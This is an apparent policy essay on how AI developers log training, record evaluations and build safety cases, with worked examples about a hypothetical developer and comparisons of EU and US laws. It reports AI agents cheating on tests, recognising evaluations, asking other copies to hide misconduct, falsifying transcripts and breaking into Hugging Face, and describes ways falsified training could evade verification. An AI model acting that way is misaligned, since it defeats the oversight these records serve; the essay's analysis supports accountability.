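The summary mainly serves copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. It gives the amount of data only in three broad ranges and omits the exact mix of sources, so a safety researcher couldn't use it to work out how much virology was in a model's training data. A provider that fails to publish an adequate summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

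### What American law requires

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to log training. Its only retention rule requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted part for five years. Since January 2026, a separate state law has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. That law also covers companies well below the frontier, and it requires documentation only of the data.

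New York's original bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, was slightly stronger. It would have required large developers to keep their unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. This would have preserved the developer's rules but not a record of the training itself. In 2026 the legislature replaced the article with one closer to California's. The new article gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so any duty to log training in New York would most likely come through that department. A developer would need to check the enacted text of Illinois SB 315 for retention rules.

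The FRONTIER Act would not change this much. Sections 4 and 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill require certain documents to be kept, but they don't require developers to record training runs. The closest requirement is that very large developers and their outside assessors keep the materials supporting each assessment report. If an assessor relied on Marlow's reinforcement-learning records, Marlow would have to keep them for five years. Auditors and assessors could also demand any record reasonably necessary for their work, so a developer would find it awkward to explain missing records.

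| Instrument | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the record or the incident, whichever is later |
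| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Information redacted from published documents | At least 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unredacted compliance audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Assessment reports and supporting materials | At least 5 years |

Detailed logging of training is still a proposal. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should document the entire training process, including unexpected behaviour discovered along the way. The paper points to aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of flight software. It also draws on medicine, where doctors cannot judge the proper use of an AI tool without knowing how its makers built and tested it.

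The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers write flight software to meet requirements set beforehand, while a model may acquire abilities that nobody specified. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this difference and see it as a reason to keep more records. They also expect good records to reduce a careful developer's legal exposure. That seems right if the log shows that the developer acted promptly. But the log would be a plaintiff's best evidence against a developer whose engineers noted a danger in March and released the model in July, and that developer's lawyers might advise against keeping one. Voluntary record-keeping is weakest in such cases, which is a fair argument for requiring it.

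### Checking a log against the model

A regulator who receives a log also needs a way to check whether it is true. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for verifying large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed methods for checking which data a developer used. Both depend on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. A developer can hand over a hash without revealing the file.

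1. Before training starts, Marlow deposits a hash of its code, settings and random seed with the verifier. Because the seed fixes the order of the data, Marlow can't rearrange the order later to suit its story.
2. During training, Marlow saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and deposits its hash at once. In Shavit's design the chips also store hashes of the parameters they are working on, so an inspector who examines a sample of chips could discover a run that Marlow never declared.
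3. After training, Marlow gives the verifier access to the log, the data and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the hashes and compares them with the deposited ones.
4. The verifier picks some stretches of the run at random. For each one it loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the logged data with the logged code, and sees whether it arrives at the next checkpoint.
5. For the other stretches it runs a cheaper test. A model predicts text it has just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training goes on. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that Marlow logged just before it, Marlow probably trained on something else.
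6. Finally, the verifier confirms that the last checkpoint has the same hash as the model Marlow is actually running.

The fourth step is the most convincing and by far the most expensive. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and Marlow falsified 50 of them. If the verifier repeats 60 stretches at random, the chance of hitting at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − 50/1,000)^60 ≈ 95%

Repeating 60 stretches takes 6% of the original computation. For the dense trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that is 7.2 × 10^24 operations, more than it takes to train the 70-billion-parameter model in those examples. If Marlow falsified only one stretch, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, the chance that the repeated stretches include it falls to 6%. The memory test might not help either, because Marlow could add a small amount of extra data without displacing the data in the log.

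Repeating a stretch of training also rarely gives identical parameters. Chips round numbers and add them up in slightly different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps. The verifier must therefore accept a near match, which makes cheating easier. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a cheat could, with little computation, construct a false training record that passed the checks of an earlier scheme of this kind. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud reported that their procedures caught all the attacks then known from that line of research, but they tested the procedures on small language models.

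*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) later addressed the rounding problem by having the developer train at higher precision and record how it rounded borderline numbers. A verifier with a different type of chip could then reproduce the training exactly. This worked for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, several thousand times smaller than today's largest models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) used cryptography to prove that each training step was correct without revealing the data. Its system needed about 15 minutes per step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is currently too slow for frontier models.

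Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat because the training data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, often made with outside tools that have since changed. A verifier would have to rely on stored attempts and check that the scores and updates follow from them.

No law requires any of these methods. The closest the EU form comes is a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash. A hash could help with the sixth step, but a hash of the finished model shows nothing about how the developer trained it.

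### What it costs to keep the files

Checkpoints take up nearly all the space. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 2 terabytes (TB), so 1,000 checkpoints take 2,000 TB. Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage at this volume has long been about $0.021 per gigabyte a month, and about $0.001 for its slowest archive, where files can take 12 hours or more to retrieve. At those prices, storing all 1,000 checkpoints costs about $504,000 a year in standard storage or $24,000 in the archive.

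These copies are enough to test how the model behaved at each point. To repeat a stretch of training, the verifier also needs the optimiser state, which consists of running averages that the software uses to calculate its next adjustment. With a common method, the optimiser state and a more precise copy of the parameters add 12 bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint grows to 14 TB.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive, per year |
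|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checkpoints, parameters only | 2 PB | $504,000 | $24,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints that can restart training | 14 PB | $3.5 million | $168,000 |
| 20 trillion tokens of training text, in order | 80 TB | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 hashes | 32 kilobytes | Negligible | Negligible |

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the full run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $167 million. Keeping all 1,000 full checkpoints for ten years would add about 1% to that in archive storage, or about 21% in standard storage. Storage would therefore be expensive if a law required instant access to every checkpoint, but not if it allowed a few days for retrieval. These figures exclude staff time and the cost of repeating parts of the run.

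### False entries, secrets and theft

Hashes also help detect entries that someone writes late or alters. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can change a March entry without changing every later one, and a daily hash deposited outside the company would expose the attempt. Staff can still correct mistakes by adding a dated entry. The method can't stop an engineer from writing something false, although automatic measurements make a false account harder to sustain.

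Current law offers little protection against tampering with training records. Signatories to the Code must protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", but not from deliberate ones. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false ones in transparency reports. Neither clause was written for private training logs. Kierans and colleagues write that companies may use their most advanced models internally to develop successors, with less and less human supervision. A model that helps run training should not be able to edit the log, since an investigator may need to examine that model's conduct.

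Trade secrets are a weak reason not to keep a training log, because a developer can restrict who sees it. The data mix and reward rules are among a developer's most valuable assets, and the Commission designed its public summary to leave out exactly how providers curate data and train models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require its auditors to read records on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

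A duty to log training can conflict with data protection law. Training text contains names and private details, sometimes from users' conversations. European law requires companies to keep such data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Marlow could log hashes and descriptions instead of the text, but once it deletes the text, nobody can fully repeat the part of training that used it. Lawmakers would have to specify which duty prevails, or accept that some parts of training will become impossible to check.

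The checkpoints pose the greatest danger. Each of a thousand checkpoints would be worth stealing, and the early ones may be more dangerous if stolen than the released model, because Marlow had not yet trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Marlow would have to protect the archive as well as it protects the current model for as long as the law required it to keep the archive.

Marlow could reduce both the risk and the cost by keeping fewer checkpoints. It would first deposit a hash of every checkpoint, and the verifier would then choose at random which neighbouring pairs Marlow must keep. Marlow would not know in advance which stretches of training the verifier would repeat, so it would have the same reason to be honest throughout. Keeping 50 pairs would take 1.4 PB, a tenth of the full archive. An investigator could still tell when Marlow 3 began using stray passwords to within a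 few days of training.

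## Recording how a model was tested

If Marlow reports only a score from its May pathogen test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the test was too easy, too hard or badly run. Another team could find out by repeating the test, if Marlow recorded enough detail. Kierans and colleagues list opaque testing procedures among the reasons outsiders struggle to verify developers' safety claims.

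### What another team needs

The team needs to know which model Marlow tested, since "Marlow 3" could mean an April checkpoint or the July release. It also needs to know whether the safeguards were on, because a score with them on is weak evidence of the score with them off, and vice versa. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards.

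The record should give the prompts word for word. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The record should also describe the model's tools, including the program that lets it run commands and read the results, because a model that can search the scientific literature may answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Limits on computation also affect the result, because a model that reaches its limit on time or text length partway through a task fails regardless of its ability.

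Finally, the team needs the scoring rule, the full transcripts and a list of any runs that Marlow excluded, with the reason for each. With the transcripts, the team can rescore the old answers under a different rule without rerunning the model.

Even a careful repeat won't produce identical answers, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. The two teams can instead compare success rates, but these also vary. If the model got 41% of 300 answers right the first time, it could easily get 36% or 46% right on a second run.

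### A specimen record

Testing software can record most of this information automatically. Inspect, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every test. The table uses the fields in UK AISI's *Log Files*, with invented entries for Marlow's May test, in which the model was asked 60 questions five times each.

| Field | What it holds | Marlow's entry |
|---|---|---|
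| `version` | Version of the file format | 2 |
| `status` | Whether the run finished | Success |
| `eval` | Task, model and time of creation | Pathogen troubleshooting, 60 questions; Marlow 3; 12 May, 09:14 |
| `plan` | Method of getting answers, and model settings | Full instructions; literature search; at most 40 searches per attempt |
| `results` | Overall scores | 123 of 300 answers correct (41%) |
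| `stats` | Amount of text the model read and wrote | 18 million tokens in, 6 million out |
| `error` | Details of a failed run | Empty |
| `tags` and `metadata` | Labels and notes | Checkpoint hash; safeguards off; names of the testers |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to labels and notes | 13 May: a tester corrects the checkpoint hash |
| `samples` | Every attempt, with question, answer, expected answer and score | 300 attempts |
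| `reductions` | Combined scores for repeated attempts | One score for each of the 60 questions |

The safeguards and the checkpoint hash appear under `metadata` because Marlow has to enter them itself. If a tester forgets to enter them, the log will look complete but will be missing two of the most important facts.

Inspect also writes a log when a run crashes. If Marlow retries the run, Inspect creates a new file with the same task number and leaves the old one in place, so a reader who receives both files can match them. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. Marlow would need to change that setting to record every exchange.

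Staff sometimes have good reason to change a result, for instance when the automatic scorer has misread an answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the tool can keep a score's earlier values and record who marked an attempt as invalid, when and why. It can do the same for settings that staff change during a run. But it also lets users alter a log and save it again, so this history is more useful for preventing confusion than fraud. Depositing a hash of each log outside the company, as with training records, would make later changes detectable.

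The record should also include the version of the testing software. UK AISI's list of recent fixes to Inspect includes one for blank options that shifted the letters of multiple-choice answers, and another for long answers from Google's Gemini models that stopped too early. Either fault could lower a score without any change in the model.

These files are small compared with an archive of checkpoints. A log can reach several gigabytes, but at the cloud prices used earlier, storing 5 GB costs about $1.26 a year. Publishing the transcripts is harder than storing them. Marlow's include working advice on a pathogen, so it can't simply publish them, and published questions might end up in later models' training data. Marlow could instead keep a complete record under restricted access and publish a shorter account.

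### New York's replication duty

New York came close to requiring a record of this kind. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

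The duty applied only to tests that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required, and only "as and when reasonably possible". It gave no third party a right to see the records. The Attorney General could ask for the safety protocol, but the clause on test records did not require the developer to hand them over. The duty would probably have been most useful in a later investigation, when the state could demand the records and the developer could no longer claim that it had never made any.

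Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text, but the amendment that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the duty to keep enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. The amendment requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to say how far outside evaluators took part.

The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The tracker also lists the original text as taking effect on 19 March, so the replication duty may formally have been in force for eight days.

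The amendment also changed when Marlow would have to finish its test records. The original text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for purposes such as developing or evaluating the model. Marlow 3 was already in internal use in May, so the records would arguably have been due then. Under the new article, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to others, which Marlow does in July.

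California's law does not close the gap, because the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Both states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A summary from Marlow that left out a bad run might well be misleading, but the state would have trouble proving it without the test records. New York's law also does not ensure that an outsider sees the test as it happens. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that the amended act leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

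New York could restore part of the duty without new legislation. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover a rule requiring developers to submit the details of their tests. It is less clear whether the office could make them keep transcripts they never submit.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more than either state does. Its safety chapter lists reproducibility as one mark of a rigorous evaluation. In their reports to the AI Office, signatories must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they drew out the model's abilities. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the office asks.

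Five samples can show what a test looked like but are too few to check it. If a model cheated in 5% of a large set of attempts, five random samples would include a case of cheating only about 23% of the time. The office would need 59 samples to raise that to 95%. The Code's reports also go to the regulator, so a university team could not use them to repeat a test. Still, to meet the Code, a signatory would have to keep most of what New York's original text required.

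### One model, three results

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one line of the record can matter. METR gives a model software tasks and compares its success with how long each task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run unattended.

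GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
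|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly in three, fails in four and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the testers discard those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above half, so the scoring rule determines whether the task falls within the model's horizon. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

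METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had produced a much clearer result of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding whether to trust the model with a long programming job should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried that the model could attack a computer network has reason to look at the cheating itself, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes some of the same skills. A law that fixed one scoring rule would therefore suit some purposes badly. A better law would require developers to state the rule they used and keep the transcripts,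 so that others can apply a different one.

### What a clean result proves

In June, Marlow turns on its biology filters and sends the model 300 requests for help with the pathogen step from the May test. None gets a useful answer. Marlow would like to report that the filters work, and perhaps use the result in a safety case.

If the filters fail in a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

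(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 requests the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but if it were above 1%, Marlow would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean result.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
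| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even the bound from 3,000 clean trials allows for many failures in a product with millions of users. It gives less assurance against someone who can keep trying. If each request had a 1% chance of getting through, a person who sent 100 independent requests would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If Marlow wrote 60 requests and sent each five times, and the filters always treated the same wording the same way, it has run only 60 independent trials, and the bound is 4.9%. The requests must also resemble the ones that the filters will face after release. A test with 300 requests from Marlow's own staff is weak evidence of how the filters would handle an attacker who spends weeks looking for wording that works.

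Excluding runs can invalidate the result. Suppose Marlow sent 330 requests and dropped 30 as technical errors. If those 30 were all failures of the filters, the observed failure rate is 9%. Marlow could also repeat the whole test until it showed no failures and report only that set, and readers would not know about the others. With a true failure rate of 1%, a set of 300 requests has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of 20 sets shows none is about 63%.

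### Models that recognise tests

Running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose Marlow runs 300 tests to see whether its model misuses stray passwords, and the model recognises 270 of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its misuse rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can give a bound on its behaviour in ordinary use.

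METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR could see this because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw written reasoning. A transcript of only the final answers would not show it. Even the full reasoning may be misleading if the developer scored it during training. The training log should show whether this happened.

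METR was reassured that the model cheated so openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence of misconduct. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer such tendencies, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

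That makes a clean result hard to interpret, because the developer may have fixed the problem or the model may have become better at hiding it. I would give the result much more weight if the developer could also show that the model behaved the same way in ordinary work, where it had no sign of a test.

A test can also miss an ability that the model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. In one example from UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, a model got a question wrong on one attempt because it had trouble writing a correctly formed command to a tool. A tester who saw only the score might conclude that the model didn't know the answer. Vague instructions, missing tools, a refusal to answer or too little computation can also hide an ability.

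Suppose Marlow tests whether its model can design a laboratory procedure, allows one attempt at each of 300 problems, and sees no success. The formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but only for the prompt, tools and amount of computation used in the test. The bound doesn't apply to somebody who downloads the model, removes its safeguards and spends a month improving the prompts. A reader would want to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability before treating the result as evidence that the model lacks it.

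### What the Hugging Face records made possible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

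The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them, and that they knew the attack was outside their task.

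The choice of transcripts affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The second set overlapped with the first, but it led the investigators to expand and revise their report substantially. To check coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but included a bit over 90% of the activity itself because some pieces were missing.

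The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. They never found out why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

The investigators also had reason to doubt some of the entries. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified because they mistakenly believed an automatic scorer would read them. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board before OpenAI copied it. A developer could avoid much of this doubt by sending each entry, as soon as it is made, to storage that the agents under test cannot reach.

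Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, including omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. It was also one of the two models they were investigating, and they could not be sure its reports were honest. They could not question the other model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

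OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, which could take weeks or months. To do this, investigators would need the training log as well as the test transcripts.

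## Arguing from the records that a model is safe enough

By July, Marlow has its training records, the May pathogen test and the June filter test. If the law only requires disclosure, Marlow publishes a summary of them and releases Marlow 3. If the law requires Marlow to demonstrate safety, the company must also persuade a reviewer that the model is safe enough, and any doubt the reviewer still has counts against release.

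How hard it is to show that a model is safe enough depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and on the standard of proof, which determines how sure the reviewer must be. Suppose the reviewer thinks it 70% likely that the remaining risk is below the legal limit. Marlow can release the model if it has to show that this is more likely than not, but not if it has to make the reviewer 95% sure. If the government instead has to show that the risk is above the limit, Marlow can release the model under either standard, because the reviewer thinks that only 30% likely. Legislators must also choose the limit, which means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

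### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into a claim that the system is safe enough, an argument for the claim, evidence supporting the argument, and the setting in which the claim holds. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to give convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Marlow might claim that Marlow 3 does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence would be its test records, and the argument would explain why those records support the claim. Disclosure laws generally don't require the argument, so Marlow could publish the model's score of 41% on the pathogen questions without explaining why 41% is low enough.

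A safety case also goes further than the company-wide safety framework that California already requires. If Marlow's framework lets it release any model that scores below 50%, the May result shows that Marlow followed its framework. In a safety case, Marlow would also have to explain why such a model is safe to release.

Safety cases spread through industries such as petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had mostly followed fixed design rules, which critics thought gave them too little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. AI developers have only recently begun to try them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some are exploring documents of this kind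 and ways to estimate the remaining risk from safeguard tests.

### The main lines of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments by why a catastrophe would not happen. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model could cause one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably behaves as intended even though it could cause a catastrophe. Developers can use the same arguments when the danger comes from the model itself, but the safeguards must then hold against the model as well as its users.

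Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on the inability argument and turn to the others as models improve. They rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but only for weaker models, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of those abilities. For very advanced systems, they suggest developers could also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

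### A worked case on biological weapons

Marlow first has to define its terms. A "novice" is someone with no laboratory training. "Materially help" means help beyond what that person could get from textbooks and the internet without AI. The case covers 12 months of release through Marlow's own servers, with the filters on. Customers can't fine-tune the model or download its parameters.

Marlow can take the structure from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a model lacks the ability to contribute to cyberattacks. A developer lists the ways a model could contribute to an attack, designs test tasks that stand in for each, decides how to run the tests, and explains how the results bear on the main claim.

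Marlow's outside biologists list the stages a novice would have to complete and the help a model could give with each. Marlow can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it uses the 60 troubleshooting questions and a trial with harmless laboratory work. Fifty novices use only the internet, and another 50 use the internet and Marlow 3 without filters. Five people in the first group finish the work, and eight in the second do. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +19. The trial is therefore consistent with the model giving no help, but also with it nearly tripling a novice's chance of success.

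Marlow tries the inability argument first. Clymer and colleagues give more than 50% accuracy on questions about bioweapon development as an example of a warning sign, and Marlow 3 scored 41%. But they also require that the model stay below 50% after fine-tuning, to guard against under-elicitation. Marlow trains a copy on answers written by experts, and the copy scores 58%, so the inability argument fails.

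If the copy had scored 43%, Marlow would still have had to show that the fine-tuning brought out most of the model's ability and that a 7-point margin was enough to allow for better methods over the next year. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of a task. A model that fails even those is further from danger than one that narrowly fails the hard version.

Marlow therefore turns to its safeguards. The complete case needs every claim in the table, and a serious failure in any one of them could undermine the conclusion.

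| Claim | Marlow's evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The biologists found the main ways the model could help | Their list, and their reasons for leaving things out | A novice finds another way, perhaps by combining the model with other software |
| The tests stand in for the real work | The 60 questions and the trial with 100 novices | Real work requires different skills, or the trial was too small |
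| Without filters, the model helps with troubleshooting but not with the other stages | Scores of the original model and the fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuning missed part of the model's ability |
| The filters block this help | 300 requests, with no useful answer | Attackers find wording that Marlow's staff didn't try |
| Nobody can avoid the filters | Security tests; no downloads or fine-tuning by customers | Someone steals the parameters |
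| The case remains valid for 12 months | Monitoring, and a list of changes that require a new case | Users discover better prompts, or Marlow connects the model to a new tool |
| The remaining risk is low enough | An estimate, given below | The estimate relies on numbers that nobody has measured |

Buhl and colleagues show one way to keep a case from going out of date. Their example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for additional training using a tenth of the original computation. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

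The last claim requires arithmetic. Suppose 100 novices a year make a serious attempt at a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. Suppose the model's help triples that chance, adding 2 in 100,000, which is about the largest increase consistent with the trial. With no failures in 300 requests, the failure rate could still be 1%. Marlow suspends an account after ten blocked requests, so at that rate a person with one account has about a 10% chance of getting a useful answer.

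added risk per year ≈ 100 × 0.10 × 0.00002 = 0.0002

This is a 1 in 5,000 chance of an additional attack each year. Whether that is low enough depends on the limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of release as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and Marlow 3 is well within that. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be less than 1 in 10 million. The estimate for Marlow 3 is 2,000 times higher. Neither paper proposes its figure as a legal limit, but the gap between them shows little agreement on what "safe enough" means.

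The estimate also shows that Marlow would gain more from checking its customers' identities than from adding questions to the May test. If a person can open ten accounts and send 100 requests, the chance of a useful answer rises to 63% and the added risk to about 0.13%, which exceeds even the looser limit. However, the number of novices and their original chance of success are guesses, and if either is ten times too low, the estimated risk is too.

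Marlow's own staff may not notice the problem with multiple accounts, because their job is to show that the model is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had described it as safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, proposed renaming such documents "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for possible failures. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a risk case against the developer's safety case, and that the reviewer consider both, as in a trial.

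### How the same evidence fares under five legal standards

Legislators have proposed or adopted several tests for whether a model is safe enough. The tests differ on whether safeguards can make up for a dangerous ability, and whether a model's benefits can make up for its risk. Marlow would therefore get different results under different tests, even with the same evidence.

| Standard | Do filters count? | Do benefits count? | Likely result for Marlow 3 |
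|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | No | No | Fails, and further duties apply |
| SB 1047, as passed | Yes | Indirectly | Probably passes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Probably passes |
| Senate duty of care | Presumably | Unknown | Unknown |

Early versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. Marlow couldn't have made this determination, however good its filters were, because its fine-tuned copy scored 58%. That would not have banned Marlow 3, but Marlow would have had to meet the bill's other duties, such as being able to shut the model down. Clymer and colleagues called the requirement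 nebulous because the bill did not explain what evidence a developer should use or what assumptions it could make.

The version the legislature passed instead required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. American courts usually judge reasonable care by asking what a sensible company would have done, given the danger and the cost of precautions. Marlow would probably pass if its filters and account checks were as good as its competitors', but it might well fail if an employee had warned that people could open ten accounts and Marlow had declined to pay for a cheap identity check.

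Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories set and justify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, including a safety margin. They go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. Suppose Marlow wrote in January that it would release a model scoring above 50% after fine-tuning only if its filters let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Its 300 clean results are too few to show this, which would take about 3,000. Another company with the same evidence and a limit of 1 in 100 could release its model, unless the AI Office rejected the limit as too loose.

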